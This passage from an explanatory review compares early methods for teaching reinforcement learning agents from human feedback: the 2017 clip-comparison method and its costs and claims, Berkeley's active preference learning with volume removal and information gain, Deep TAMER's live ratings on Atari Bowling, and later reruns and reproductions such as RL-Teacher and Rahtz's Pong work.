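Single frames worked much worse than clips. The researchers tested this only on the robots, because the Atari reward model needs several consecutive frames anyway. In 700 comparisons, a person sees 1,400 frames when judging single frames and between 21,000 and 84,000 when judging clips. A clip was therefore more useful than a single frame, but less useful per frame. Comparing the two over the same number of judgments is fair to the person's time, since very short clips take almost as long to judge as longer ones.

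The researchers also tested whether scores would work better than comparisons. In this version, the reward model learned to predict each clip's total true reward, which the program supplied. Comparisons worked much better on the robots, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to predict. On Atari, where the learning algorithm uses little more than the sign of each reward, neither approach was consistently better. The program's scores were perfectly accurate, so the test doesn't show how well human scores would work. The researchers say that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they published no data on this.

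The results of two of the other changes, training one reward model instead of three and dropping the ℓ2 penalty, appear only in the curves.

### What a run cost

Christiano and colleagues estimate that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour. The computing figure is for a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card, at about $700 a month. For labour, they assume 5,000 labels in five hours at the US minimum wage. They argue that reducing the number of labels much further would gain little, because computing already costs about as much as labour. The conference version omits the estimate and this argument.

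The labour figure is on the low side. At 5 seconds a pair, 5,500 comparisons would cost about $55. The figure also excludes the contractors' practice games, the researchers' time and any failed runs. At $61 a run, one human-feedback run on each of the seven games would cost about $430, so a rerun was affordable even if the true cost was several times higher.

The method takes little human effort because people watch only a small part of the agent's behaviour. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million the agent takes. This fits the paper's claim of less than 1%, but is well above the 0.1% in DeepMind's announcement.

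### The claims a reproduction would have to confirm

The June paper makes several claims that could be true or false independently of each other:

1. On the eight robot tasks, 700 synthetic labels train an agent to nearly the same score as the true reward.
2. On the same tasks, 700 labels from a person who doesn't know the algorithm are worth at least half as many synthetic ones.
3. With 1,400 synthetic labels, robot agents do slightly better than with the true reward.
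4. With synthetic labels, agents reach or approach the true-reward score on Pong, BeamRider, Seaquest and Qbert, and make clear progress on Breakout and SpaceInvaders without reaching it.
5. With 5,500 human labels, agents do about as well on most Atari games as with 3,300 to 5,500 synthetic ones, but fail on Qbert.
6. Human labels beat synthetic ones on Ant, and beat A2C's training on the true reward on Enduro.
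7. About an hour of comparisons is enough to teach a behaviour that has no programmed score, such as a backflip.
8. Agents do much worse if all the labels come from the start of training.
9. On the robots, comparisons of clips teach the agent more than the same number of comparisons of single frames, and predicting comparisons works better than predicting a clip's total reward.

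## How did the Berkeley method choose which comparisons to ask for?

The June 2017 method draws its questions from the agent's recent behavior. A month later, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that constructs both trajectories for each question from scratch, so that the answer rules out as many wrong guesses as possible about what the person wants.

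The Berkeley researchers tested their method on simulated driving among other moving vehicles, not on Atari games or the MuJoCo benchmark tasks. Their reward was a weighted sum of hand-designed features rather than a deep network.

### A reward with a handful of unknown numbers

The method scores a whole trajectory ξ by

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … ,

where each feature φ measures one aspect of the trajectory and each weight w states how much the person cares about it. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, a follow-up that builds on the 2017 method, used four features for driving: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to other vehicles. The software therefore has to learn four numbers, compared with more than 60,000 in the June method's Atari reward model. Doubling every weight changes no preference, so the method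 only considers weight vectors of length 1 or less.

The drawback is that the designer must know in advance what people care about. If no feature measures braking, a passenger who hates sudden braking can't teach this to the car, however many questions they answer.

Bıyık and Sadigh model the person's answers with the same Bradley–Terry formula as the June method. The difference between the scores of trajectories A and B is w·ψ, where ψ is the list of differences between their features.

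The June method looks for one reward model that fits the answers, while the Berkeley method keeps a probability distribution over all possible weight vectors. This distribution shows what is still uncertain about the weights. After each answer, the Berkeley method multiplies each vector's plausibility by the probability that vector gave to the answer, so vectors that made the answer unlikely lose most of their plausibility.

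No simple formula describes the resulting distribution, so the software represents it by a sample, which in 2018 contained 1,000 weight vectors. It draws them with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits plausible vectors more often than implausible ones and adjusts its step size. The distribution is log-concave, so it has a single peak and the walk can't get stuck on a minor one. To speed up the sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley–Terry probability with min(1, exp(w·ψ)) if the person chose A, and with min(1, exp(−w·ψ)) if they chose B. This approximation penalizes only vectors that disagree with the answer.

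### Volume removal

The method's name for total plausibility is volume. Before any question it is 1, and each answer removes some of it. The program doesn't know which answer the person will give, so it rates a question by the less useful of the two answers and picks the question with the highest rating:

maximise, over all pairs, min { E[1 − P(A preferred)], E[1 − P(B preferred)] },

where E is the average over the sampled weight vectors.

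For example, suppose only speed and distance from other cars matter, and four weight vectors are equally likely: (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). The first number is the weight on speed. Suppose also that the person never makes a mistake.

In one possible question, drive A is one unit faster and drive B keeps one unit more distance. A scores higher under the first two vectors and B under the last two, so either answer removes half the volume. In another, A is one unit faster but B keeps three units more distance. A scores higher only under the first vector, because 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.2 × 3. Choosing A would remove three quarters of the volume, but choosing B would remove only a quarter. The program rates the first question at a half and the second at a quarter, so it selects the first. Another question that splits the remaining two vectors evenly would then identify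 the right one.

### Constructing the two drives

The program searches over control inputs rather than paths, so that every trajectory it considers is one the car could follow. A question consists of a starting state, the actions of the other vehicles and two sequences of control inputs for the car, which the simulator turns into two trajectories. A quasi-Newton optimiser, which uses the slope and estimated curvature of the objective, adjusts the inputs to increase the volume removed.

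Both drives start from the same state with the same traffic, so neither can look better because of a lucky start, as one could in the June experiments.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) says the search has two dimensions for every control at every time step, plus those of the starting state. Even ten time steps, two controls and a starting state of four numbers would make 44 dimensions. The objective also has many local peaks, so the optimiser may stop at a poor one.

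### What Sadigh and colleagues proved and tested

Choosing the best next question is a greedy strategy, and a program that planned several questions ahead might do better. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how much better it could do. As Bıyık and Sadigh state the result, the greedy method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so the greedy method removes at least 95% as much volume with 60 questions as the best strategy does with 20.

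The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question never removes more volume if asked later than if asked earlier. The 2018 version ignores errors from sampling and from an optimiser that stops too soon. The bound also does not directly show how close the estimated weights are to the person's, because it applies only to volume.

In the driving simulator, the method approached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively and methods that chose questions actively but didn't synthesise them. Sadigh and colleagues measured progress by the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weight vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. This measure requires knowing the true weights, so the test used feedback from a simulated person.

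Two vectors can have a high alignment and still represent noticeably different preferences. The vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) from the example have an alignment of 0.94, but a unit of speed counts four times as much as a unit of distance in the first and only one and a half times as much in the second.

Sadigh and colleagues also ran a study with human participants. Bıyık and Sadigh later found that users had very similar driving preferences, and described this as consistent with the 2017 results. The agreement is reassuring, because the method should find that most people want to stay in their lane and avoid crashes. But it also makes driving an easy test of learning personal preferences. If nearly everyone wants the same thing, weights learned from one person will predict the next person's answers fairly well before that person has answered any questions.

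### Asking in batches

The 2017 method was slow to synthesise questions. Bıyık and Sadigh measured how long it took per question on five simulated tasks, and compared it with a new version that prepares ten questions at once.

| Task | One question at a time (seconds per question) | Batches of ten (seconds per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
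| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 |

At these speeds, 150 driving questions would take 3.3 hours of computing with the 2017 method and about 14 minutes with batches. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that part of the difference arises because the batch version also selects questions from 500,000 pairs of trajectories, which the program generated beforehand with random controls, instead of synthesising them.

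The ten highest-rated questions tend to be nearly identical, so they would make a poor batch. Successive elimination, the best of the four selection rules in the 2018 paper, starts with the 200 highest-rated questions. It finds the two most similar questions, discards the lower-rated one, and repeats this until ten remain.

Batches should need more questions in total, because the program chooses all ten before it sees any of the answers. The 2017 method did learn from the fewest questions on an artificial test system whose controls were themselves the features. But it did worse than the batch methods on Lunar Lander and Tosser, probably because the optimiser stopped at poor local peaks. The advantage of synthesis that Sadigh and colleagues found in driving therefore doesn't hold for every task. These tests reran the 2017 method on new tasks, but they weren't independent, since Sadigh co-wrote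 both papers.

Two of the tasks are closer to the June experiments. Tosser is a MuJoCo robot that throws a capsule-shaped object towards two baskets, and Swimmer is one of the eight robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used. For Swimmer, Bıyık and Sadigh gave a simulated user random weights on three features (horizontal displacement, vertical displacement and total distance) and measured how well the program recovered them. This doesn't match the June result, because they didn't train a policy and compare its score with that of one trained on the true reward. They had also shortened the tasks, according to Bıyık and colleagues, to keep the search for questions manageable.

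Ten people then answered 150 questions chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in one scenario, in which the researchers fixed the speed and the program chose only the steering. Two of the ten had unusual preferences. One would rather crash than leave the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. Tosser took about 100 answers, and people's preferences varied more. Some wanted the green basket and others the red, and some preferred a throw that went too far to one that landed in the wrong basket, because it was at least an attempt at the right basket.

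### A perfect score for a useless question

In 2019, *Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, showed that volume removal has a basic flaw. If the program shows the same trajectory twice, every weight vector gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer removes half of the volume from every vector. Half is the maximum, because the two answers' probabilities add up to 1. The question therefore gets a perfect score, even though the answer doesn't change how plausible the vectors are relative to each other.

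Pairs that are almost identical have the same problem. In the paper's example, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. This question divides the possible speeds in half, but hardly anyone could tell the difference. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimiser usually failed to find the best-scoring question and stopped at a more useful one.

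They replaced volume with information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the program can't predict the person's answer. The second is high when the person would be so unsure that even their exact weights wouldn't predict the answer. The best question is therefore one whose answer the program can't predict but the person finds easy to give. The ensemble rule in the June method also avoids choosing identical clips.

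The table illustrates the difference using the four weight vectors from the earlier example. It compares three questions that all trade speed against distance in equal amounts.

| Difference between the drives | Volume removed, Bradley–Terry formula | Volume removed, 2018 approximation | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One unit of each | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Ten units of each | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

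Volume removal with the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three comparisons the same score, while information gain scores the third much higher. A person whose weights are (0.6, 0.4) would choose the drive they prefer just 55% of the time when the difference is one unit, and 88% of the time when it is ten.

The third column shows that the flaw depends on whether the probabilities are exact or approximate. Under the approximation that Bıyık and Sadigh introduced to speed up sampling, a vector loses nothing when the two drives are identical, so the useless question scores zero. The 2019 proof doesn't cover this case, because the approximate probabilities don't add up to 1. The 2018 paper doesn't make clear whether the search for questions uses the exact formula or the approximation. The proof therefore establishes the flaw for volume removal with exact probabilities, but not necessarily for every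 program that used the idea.

In experiments with 100 simulated users on each of four tasks, including Driver and Tosser, the program learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal. Fifteen people then answered questions in the Driver and Tosser simulations, and 12 answered questions with a Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005), and on Driver and Tosser they were less likely to say that they couldn't tell the two options apart. They also preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain on the two tasks where Bıyık and colleagues checked this.

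The program can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If the burden of each question, such as the person's time, is measured on the same scale as information, the program should stop once no remaining question would provide enough information to justify its burden.

### Rewards that aren't linear

A linear reward can't express a preference for a middle value of a feature. If the only features are the speed and angle of a golf shot, a positive weight on speed makes the fastest shot the best, and a negative weight makes the slowest the best. No weight makes a medium speed the best. The designer can add a feature for distance from the ideal speed, but only if they already know what that speed is.

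Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, therefore replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar inputs have similar rewards. It gives an uncertainty for each reward estimate and can fit reward functions of almost any shape. The program still chooses questions by information gain.

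They tested it on a Fetch robot that played a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Ten people each ranked the targets privately and then answered 15 questions for each of three methods. The Gaussian process with chosen questions predicted 74% of their answers to new questions, compared with 62% for both a linear reward with chosen questions and a Gaussian process with random questions. On a nine-point scale, people gave the resulting shots average ratings of 6.9 for the Gaussian process with chosen questions, 5.1 for the one with random questions and 3.4 for the linear reward.

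The accuracy figures come from only five test questions per person, or 50 in all, so the gap is about six answers. The ratings are stronger evidence, though the task favoured the new method because a linear reward on speed and angle could never make the middle targets the best choice.

The Gaussian process's flexibility is a disadvantage when there are many features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, added Swimmer with ten features taken directly from its movements and motor torques. When the simulated user's true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 questions.

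The longer study also found a weakness in information gain. It rewards learning about every part of the reward function, so it often pairs two trajectories that the program already predicts will be bad. Some of these answers are wasted if the aim is only to find the best trajectory. Requiring each pair to include the current favourite reduced the shortfall faster at first on Driver and Swimmer, although the unrestricted version did better in the end on Driver.

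By 2024, the researchers who had developed the method had dropped both of its distinctive parts. Biyik and colleagues choose questions by information gain instead of volume removal, and they select them from random pairs because synthesis had made the earlier methods "extremely slow". They report that participants in a 2019 study of a closely related method had raised concerns about its speed. Volume removal is still an option in APReL, their open-source library for this kind of learning. Dragan, another of the 2017 authors, has since worked on a replacement for information gain, a more general rule for choosing questions proposed in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024).

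In 2021, Katz, Maleki and colleagues introduced neural networks to this line of work in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. They used a small network to compute one extra feature alongside the hand-designed driving features, and trained it on the same comparisons as the weights. The extra feature improved predictions of people's answers.

Bıyık and colleagues argued in 2023 against using a neural network for the whole reward, because such models typically need "tens of thousands of preference queries". They cite the June 2017 paper as one example, but its benchmark experiments used at most 5,500 human comparisons per task. The mini-golf robot trained with Bıyık and colleagues' method still needed far fewer, learning from 15, but its reward had only two inputs, which people had already chosen.

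## How did Deep TAMER train an Atari agent in fifteen minutes?

In Deep TAMER, a trainer watches the agent play in real time and signals approval or disapproval at any moment, whereas in the Berkeley method a person answers questions that a program constructs. As in the original TAMER, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating, but Deep TAMER uses a deep neural network to make the predictions. Warnell and colleagues released the method in September 2017 and presented it at the AAAI conference in New Orleans the following February.

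### The trainer does the planning

Write s for what the agent sees, a for an action and Ĥ(s, a) for the rating that the network predicts. The policy is then

π(s) = the action a with the highest Ĥ(s, a).

In Atari Bowling, the player moves a figure up or down to line up the shot, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. About 20 times a second, the agent predicts a rating for each of the four possible actions (up, down, bowl and do nothing) and takes the one with the highest rating. If the predictions are 0.1, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, it bowls. The agent doesn't estimate how many pins will fall, and its training doesn't use the game's score.

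Because the agent doesn't look ahead, the trainer has to approve of a well-aimed release even though it earns no points until the ball reaches the pins. A 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, formally states TAMER's assumption that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind and that the rating roughly equals Q(s, a), the expected future reward for taking action a in state s and then following that policy. If this holds, the highest-rated action is also the best one in the long run.

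Deep TAMER has no separate mechanism for exploration. The agent switches actions when disapproval lowers its prediction for the current action below its prediction for another.

### Which frames does a rating apply to?

Deep TAMER keeps TAMER's remedy for slow human reactions, which is to spread each rating over recent actions. It does this with a weight in the loss:

loss = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)².

Here h is the trainer's rating and w is the probability that the trainer was rating this frame. Warnell and colleagues assume that the delay between an action and its rating is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds.

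Suppose the trainer signals approval at second 10. The trainer needs at least 0.2 seconds to react, and the limit is 4 seconds, so the rating applies to the frames between seconds 6.0 and 9.8. At 20 frames per second, those 3.8 seconds contain 76 frames. Each frame lasts 0.05 seconds, so its weight is 0.05 / 3.8, or about 0.013, and the 76 weights add up to 1. If approval counts as 1 and the network had predicted 0.2 for the action in one of these frames, that frame adds 0.013 × (1 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.008 to the loss.

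The trainer may have been thinking of only five of those 76 frames, and the method relies on repeated ratings to distinguish them from the rest. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average rating, so an action followed by two approvals (+1) and one disapproval (−1) ends up with a prediction near 0.33. An action that only happened to occur near the ones being rated collects both approvals and disapprovals, which tend to cancel out. Trainers gave a signal about every 25 frames, or 1.25 seconds, so a typical frame falls within the windows of about three ratings.

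The network learns nothing from a frame that falls outside every window, because silence doesn't count as a neutral rating. The 4-second limit also means that a trainer shouldn't wait too long to see how a shot turns out, since a rating given five seconds after the release isn't applied to the release.

### Learning from about a thousand ratings

A thousand ratings are very little data for a network that processes raw images, so Warnell and colleagues trained the image-processing part before collecting any ratings. They had an agent play at random in simulation, stored the screens, and used them to train an autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of two networks: an encoder that compresses each input into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder that approximately reconstructs the input from that list. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed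 pixels.

They then kept the encoder and froze its 76,035 parameters. They used the ratings to train only a small network on the encoder's output, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each action. The June method's reward model, by contrast, had to learn all its weights from comparisons.

The autoencoder learns mainly to reproduce whatever fills most of the screen, so it may encode a small object like the ball poorly. It also trains only on screens that a random player reaches. This hardly matters in Bowling, where the lane looks much the same however well the agent plays, but in a game with several levels, the training screens might all come from the first.

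To get more out of each rating, the program keeps all of them, together with the frames in their windows, in a feedback replay buffer. It updates the small network in two ways:

- When a new rating arrives, it immediately trains on that rating and its frames, so that every signal has some effect on the agent's behaviour at once.
- Every ten frames, it trains on a random selection of stored ratings and their frames.

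In 100 frames, the network therefore gets ten updates from the buffer and about four from new ratings. At this pace, a 15-minute session of 18,000 frames would produce about 720 ratings. Warnell and colleagues give the total as "on the order of 1,000".

### Nine trainers and one game

Each of the nine trainers first played two games of Bowling. They then practised giving feedback for ten minutes, with an experimenter there to answer questions. After that, the experimenter reset the agent and started the recorded 15 minutes of training, which don't include the trainer's ten minutes of practice.

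After 7 minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' own average. After 15 minutes, it passed that of a professional game tester whose results DeepMind had published in 2015. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers, and the other three about matched theirs. Five trainers followed the same procedure with the original TAMER, and their agents learned nothing useful. In a January 2018 revision, Warnell and colleagues compared nine Deep TAMER trainers with nine TAMER trainers, and acknowledged that they had tested only one game and hadn't searched for the best settings.

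This evidence is stronger than the June paper's in one respect, because a lucky run or one gifted trainer can't explain the result. Warnell and colleagues had nine human-trained runs on the same game and published a learning curve for each, while Christiano and colleagues had one human-trained run per game.

The abstract's claim that the agent "performs better than humans" relies on trainers' scores from only two games each, which they played partly to get to know the game. Still, people were able to train an agent that beat their own scores. Recognising a good shot is probably easier than timing one, and an agent that has learned the right moment can repeat it more precisely than a person can.

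### What do the baselines show?

Warnell and colleagues also trained two standard algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, on the game's own points. Double DQN is a version of DQN that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate how good actions are. They ran A3C with 16 copies of the agent in parallel. Neither algorithm learned a useful policy in 15 minutes.

That was unsurprising, since such algorithms normally train for days. The longer runs in earlier publications are more informative. Even after 50 to 100 million steps, deep reinforcement learning scored only 35 to 70 points on Bowling, out of a maximum of 270. Warnell and colleagues think this is because the game rarely gives points.

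But Deep TAMER and A3C learned from very different information. A3C gets a number after the ball hits the pins and has to work out which of many earlier button presses earned it. Deep TAMER's human trainer already knows how bowling works and gives feedback about once a second. The comparison shows that live human judgment can be extremely valuable in a game where points are rare, but not that Deep TAMER is a better learning algorithm than A3C.

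The original TAMER is a fairer baseline because it learned from the same kind of ratings. Its failure shows that Deep TAMER's additions mattered. Warnell and colleagues credit both the deep network and the new training procedure, but the experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

Bowling also suits this kind of training. Each frame of the game starts with a full set of pins, and the agent needs only a position, a release and a well-timed spin. Once the agent has learned a shot that works, it can keep repeating it. That makes it hard to predict how Deep TAMER would do in a game like Seaquest, where the situation keeps changing. Bowling isn't among the seven games in the June paper, and Warnell and colleagues didn't run the June method on it, so no Atari game has results for both methods.

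### Far fewer steps than the June method

Warnell and colleagues cite the June paper and name two ways its method differs from theirs. The June method needs a simulator running in the background while the person gives feedback, and one may not be available in robotics. It also needs about 10 million steps, which requires powerful hardware, while Deep TAMER needs a few thousand and runs on an ordinary laptop.

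| | June method, one Atari game | Deep TAMER, Bowling |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 5,500 comparisons | About 1,000 ratings |
| Human time | 4.5 to 8 hours | 15 minutes, after 10 minutes of practice |
| Steps taken by the agent | 50 million | 18,000 |
| Share of the agent's behaviour that the person sees | 0.55% | All of it |

Deep TAMER used far fewer steps than the June method, although the games aren't comparable. In the June method, the agent learns from people's answers which situations are good, then has to find the actions that lead to them by trial and error. Deep TAMER doesn't need this search because the trainer rates the actions themselves.

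The claim about the simulator is less clear-cut. The June method's experience doesn't have to be simulated, but 10 million steps at 20 steps per second would take a real robot nearly six days without a break, so in practice a simulator is hard to avoid. Deep TAMER also used a simulator, to collect the screens for its autoencoder. A robot without one would first have to gather its own images. The claim is correct only because Warnell and colleagues limit it to the period of interaction with the trainer.

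The last row of the table shows Deep TAMER's disadvantages. The trainer has to watch everything the agent does, so an agent that needs 70 hours of practice, as the backflipping robot did, would need 70 hours of supervision. The trainer also has to know which action is right at each moment, whereas the June method only requires a judgment of the overall behaviour. Knowing the right action is easy in Bowling, but a person who recognises a good backflip doesn't know how hard each joint should push a tenth of a second before take-off.

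### Has anyone repeated the result?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the nine-trainer experiment on the original Atari game. Other researchers have reimplemented Deep TAMER, but mainly as a baseline for their own methods and on other tasks.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), at the University of Tokyo and the company Preferred Networks, were early to do so in *DQN-TAMER*, a little over a year after the original. They tested it on two small grid worlds, a maze of 8 × 8 squares and a task in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. The agent received coordinates or a description of the neighbouring squares, so the test didn't involve images or an encoder. A program replaced the trainer and gave positive feedback for any move that brought the agent closer to its goal. The researchers could make this feedback late, rare or limited to the first 30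 episodes.

Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was rare, and it stopped improving once feedback ended. Their own method, DQN-TAMER, coped better. It trains a DQN on the environment's reward alongside the rating network and picks the action with the highest value of

α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × Ĥ(s, a).

The weight α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so the trainer's influence halves about every 6,900 steps and the environment's reward gradually replaces it.

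This is a limitation of Deep TAMER, but the comparison is uneven because DQN-TAMER needs a programmed reward and Deep TAMER is meant for tasks that have none. The simulated trainer may also have misled any agent that relied on it alone, because it ignored walls when measuring distance and so would give negative feedback for necessary detours. Another survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), describes DQN-TAMER's advantage as slight and expresses doubt that simulated feedback represents real people, who tend to approve more than they disapprove and change their standards as the agent improves.

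A test with real people and real images followed in February 2019. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH, and compared it with their own implementation of Deep TAMER in the video game Minecraft. Two of the authors acted as trainers. Both methods used an autoencoder trained on 10,000 images from a randomly moving agent.

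In one task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep TAMER learned to reach it reliably within a few episodes, so its basic approach also works outside Bowling and when another group uses it. But it needed many more feedback signals than Deep COACH before its behaviour changed at all.

The other task was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep TAMER often stopped, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Sometimes it got stuck turning left and right in a loop. Arumugam and colleagues blame the loop on the overlapping windows, even though they had shortened the window to between 0.2 and 2 seconds. If the agent turns left and then right within the same window, a single signal counts for both turns, although the trainer meant only one. This problem would be less obvious in Bowling, where moving up and then down again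 only wastes time.

These failures come from three runs with two trainers who had designed the competing method, and the researchers chose all the settings after what they call "prolonged but informal tuning". The failures are a reason for caution about Deep TAMER in general but not about the Bowling result. Arumugam and colleagues also complain that the Deep TAMER paper doesn't report how many signals its trainers needed. This is only partly fair, because the paper gives the rough total of 1,000 for a session, though not how many it took to reach a given score or how they divided into approval and disapproval.

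### Fifty trainers on an easier Bowling

The largest test of Deep TAMER came seven years after the original. In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) presented an open-source platform for experiments with people and AI agents, and used it to have 50 people train agents with a modified Deep TAMER. The Duke University researchers built their own version of Bowling, in which the agent makes one decision per ball by choosing three numbers: where to release it, how far it rolls before it turns, and in which direction it turns. Because these numbers are continuous, the program can't compare every possible action, so a second network learns to output the action with the highest predicted rating.

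Each of the 50 people trained a Bowling agent for five minutes. Agents trained by the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests scored on average 10 points more than two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and SAC, after the same training time. The result was similar for all 50 people. Deep TAMER also learned faster than the two algorithms in a maze where the agent had to find a treasure, but did no better than them in a game of hide-and-seek.

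The same group soon got a less favourable result. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) again recruited 50 people and used the same modified Bowling, but with ten minutes of feedback instead of five. This time all the methods performed about equally well, including reinforcement learning without human help. The extra five minutes may have been enough for the standard algorithms to catch up.

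The modified game removes what made Bowling hard, so neither experiment is a reproduction. In the Atari version, a long series of button presses separates the agent's decisions from the points, whereas in the Duke version the points follow directly from a single decision, so an algorithm can learn from the score without a trainer. The studies do show, with a much larger sample than nine people, that people with no knowledge of the algorithm can use Deep TAMER. However, they aren't fully independent of the original, because the Army Research Laboratory funded both, and Nicholas Waytowich, one of Deep TAMER's inventors, is a co-author of *GUIDE*.

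*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Variance-Reduced*, a manuscript on a freelancer's profile page, mentions a comparison with Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling with a real trainer. The manuscript is too weak a source to show that Deep TAMER's result was reproduced.

The closest published result on the original game comes from *FRESH* (2020), which uses a different method. It trains a network to generalise a person's feedback, uses an ensemble to estimate how confident the network is, and then uses the predicted feedback for reward shaping. Its agents averaged 187 points in Atari Bowling, and the best scored over 200. The paper puts the average at 21.4% above a human expert, which implies that the expert scored about 154, far below the maximum of 270. The result supports the idea that human feedback helps a great deal in Bowling. But it doesn't count as matching Deep TAMER with comparable feedback,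 because reward shaping builds on the game's own reward, which Deep TAMER never uses.

### Treating the rating as a reward

The *GUIDE* study was mainly about a successor to Deep TAMER. Trainers move the mouse over a window to give a continuous rating between −1 and 1 at every step, instead of pressing a button now and then. The method shifts the ratings back by a fixed delay, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other tasks, so it doesn't need to spread each rating over a span of time. It then adds each rating to the environment's reward, and a standard algorithm maximises the total over time, so the agent takes future rewards into account, unlike in Deep TAMER. A second network learns to imitate the trainer's ratings and supplies them when the trainer leaves, which addresses the problem that Arakawa and colleagues had found.

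On the maze and hide-and-seek tasks, Zhang and colleagues report success rates up to 40 percentage points higher than with their version of Deep TAMER, averaged over all 50 trainers. Part of this advantage must come from the environment's reward, which Deep TAMER didn't receive. They also found that people who scored better on the cognitive tests trained better agents, but the correlation they print, 7.522, can't be right because a correlation can't exceed 1.

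In August 2025, *Pref-GUIDE* returned to the idea behind the June 2017 method. People still rate the agent live, as in *GUIDE*, but *Pref-GUIDE* applies preference-based learning to these ratings instead of only training a network to predict their exact values.

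## Who reran the June 2017 experiments, and how much did they confirm?

OpenAI released code for the June method within two months. In 2018 Matthew Rahtz, working alone on a side project, finished a reproduction that covered two of the seven Atari games and none of the robot tasks. OpenAI and DeepMind did the largest rerun themselves.

### OpenAI's own code

OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* (2017) appeared on 3 August, 52 days after the June paper. It announced RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the June system with three parts: a reward model that works with any learning algorithm, example agents, and a web page where a person compares clips. OpenAI said the code was under 1,000 lines of Python, excluding the agents.

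The documentation of *rl-teacher* includes a test on a version of Hopper. The user trains one agent on the true reward and another on 1,400 synthetic labels. In the June experiments, training on that many synthetic labels had worked slightly better than training on the true reward. The developers published the learning curves as a check that the software worked, without final scores or repeated runs. The curves show that an agent can learn Hopper with this code, but they aren't enough to establish whether synthetic labels beat the true reward.

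RL-Teacher simplified the timing of the questions. In the June robot experiments, the rate of questions fell during training, but the total kept growing slowly for as long as training lasted. RL-Teacher's rate for synthetic labels decays exponentially, so the total levels off at a number the user sets in advance. When a person provides the labels, the program asks for one every few seconds unless the user sets a limit.

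The developers also taught robots tricks from human comparisons. Their videos show Hopper doing a backflip again, Walker dancing like a ballerina and Half-Cheetah tap-dancing. The developers describe these videos as "cherry-picked", so they don't show how often the training worked.

Max Harms, who wrote much of RL-Teacher, extended it to Atari and changed how the program collects comparisons. His version sorts the clips with a red-black tree, a data structure that places a new item by comparing it with one near the middle of the order, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on. About seven comparisons can rank a clip against 100 others. A mistake does more harm, though, because a wrong first answer puts the clip in the wrong half of the order, and later comparisons can't move it back. The *rl-teacher* documentation includes no Atari scores for this version.

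RL-Teacher made the experiments easier to rerun, but it isn't independent confirmation, because its developers credit its design to Christiano and Amodei, two of the June paper's authors.

### An outsider's reproduction of Pong and Enduro

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes the project as a way to improve his machine learning skills. It took about eight months, so he can't have finished before February 2018. He wrote his own reward model and labelling program, but adapted the A2C code from OpenAI's public library.

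He started with a task of his own, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and trained the agent on synthetic labels. He then did the same with Pong, which took 10 to 13 hours on 16 processor cores. He said the project's Pong agents could beat the computer every time, which fits the June result.

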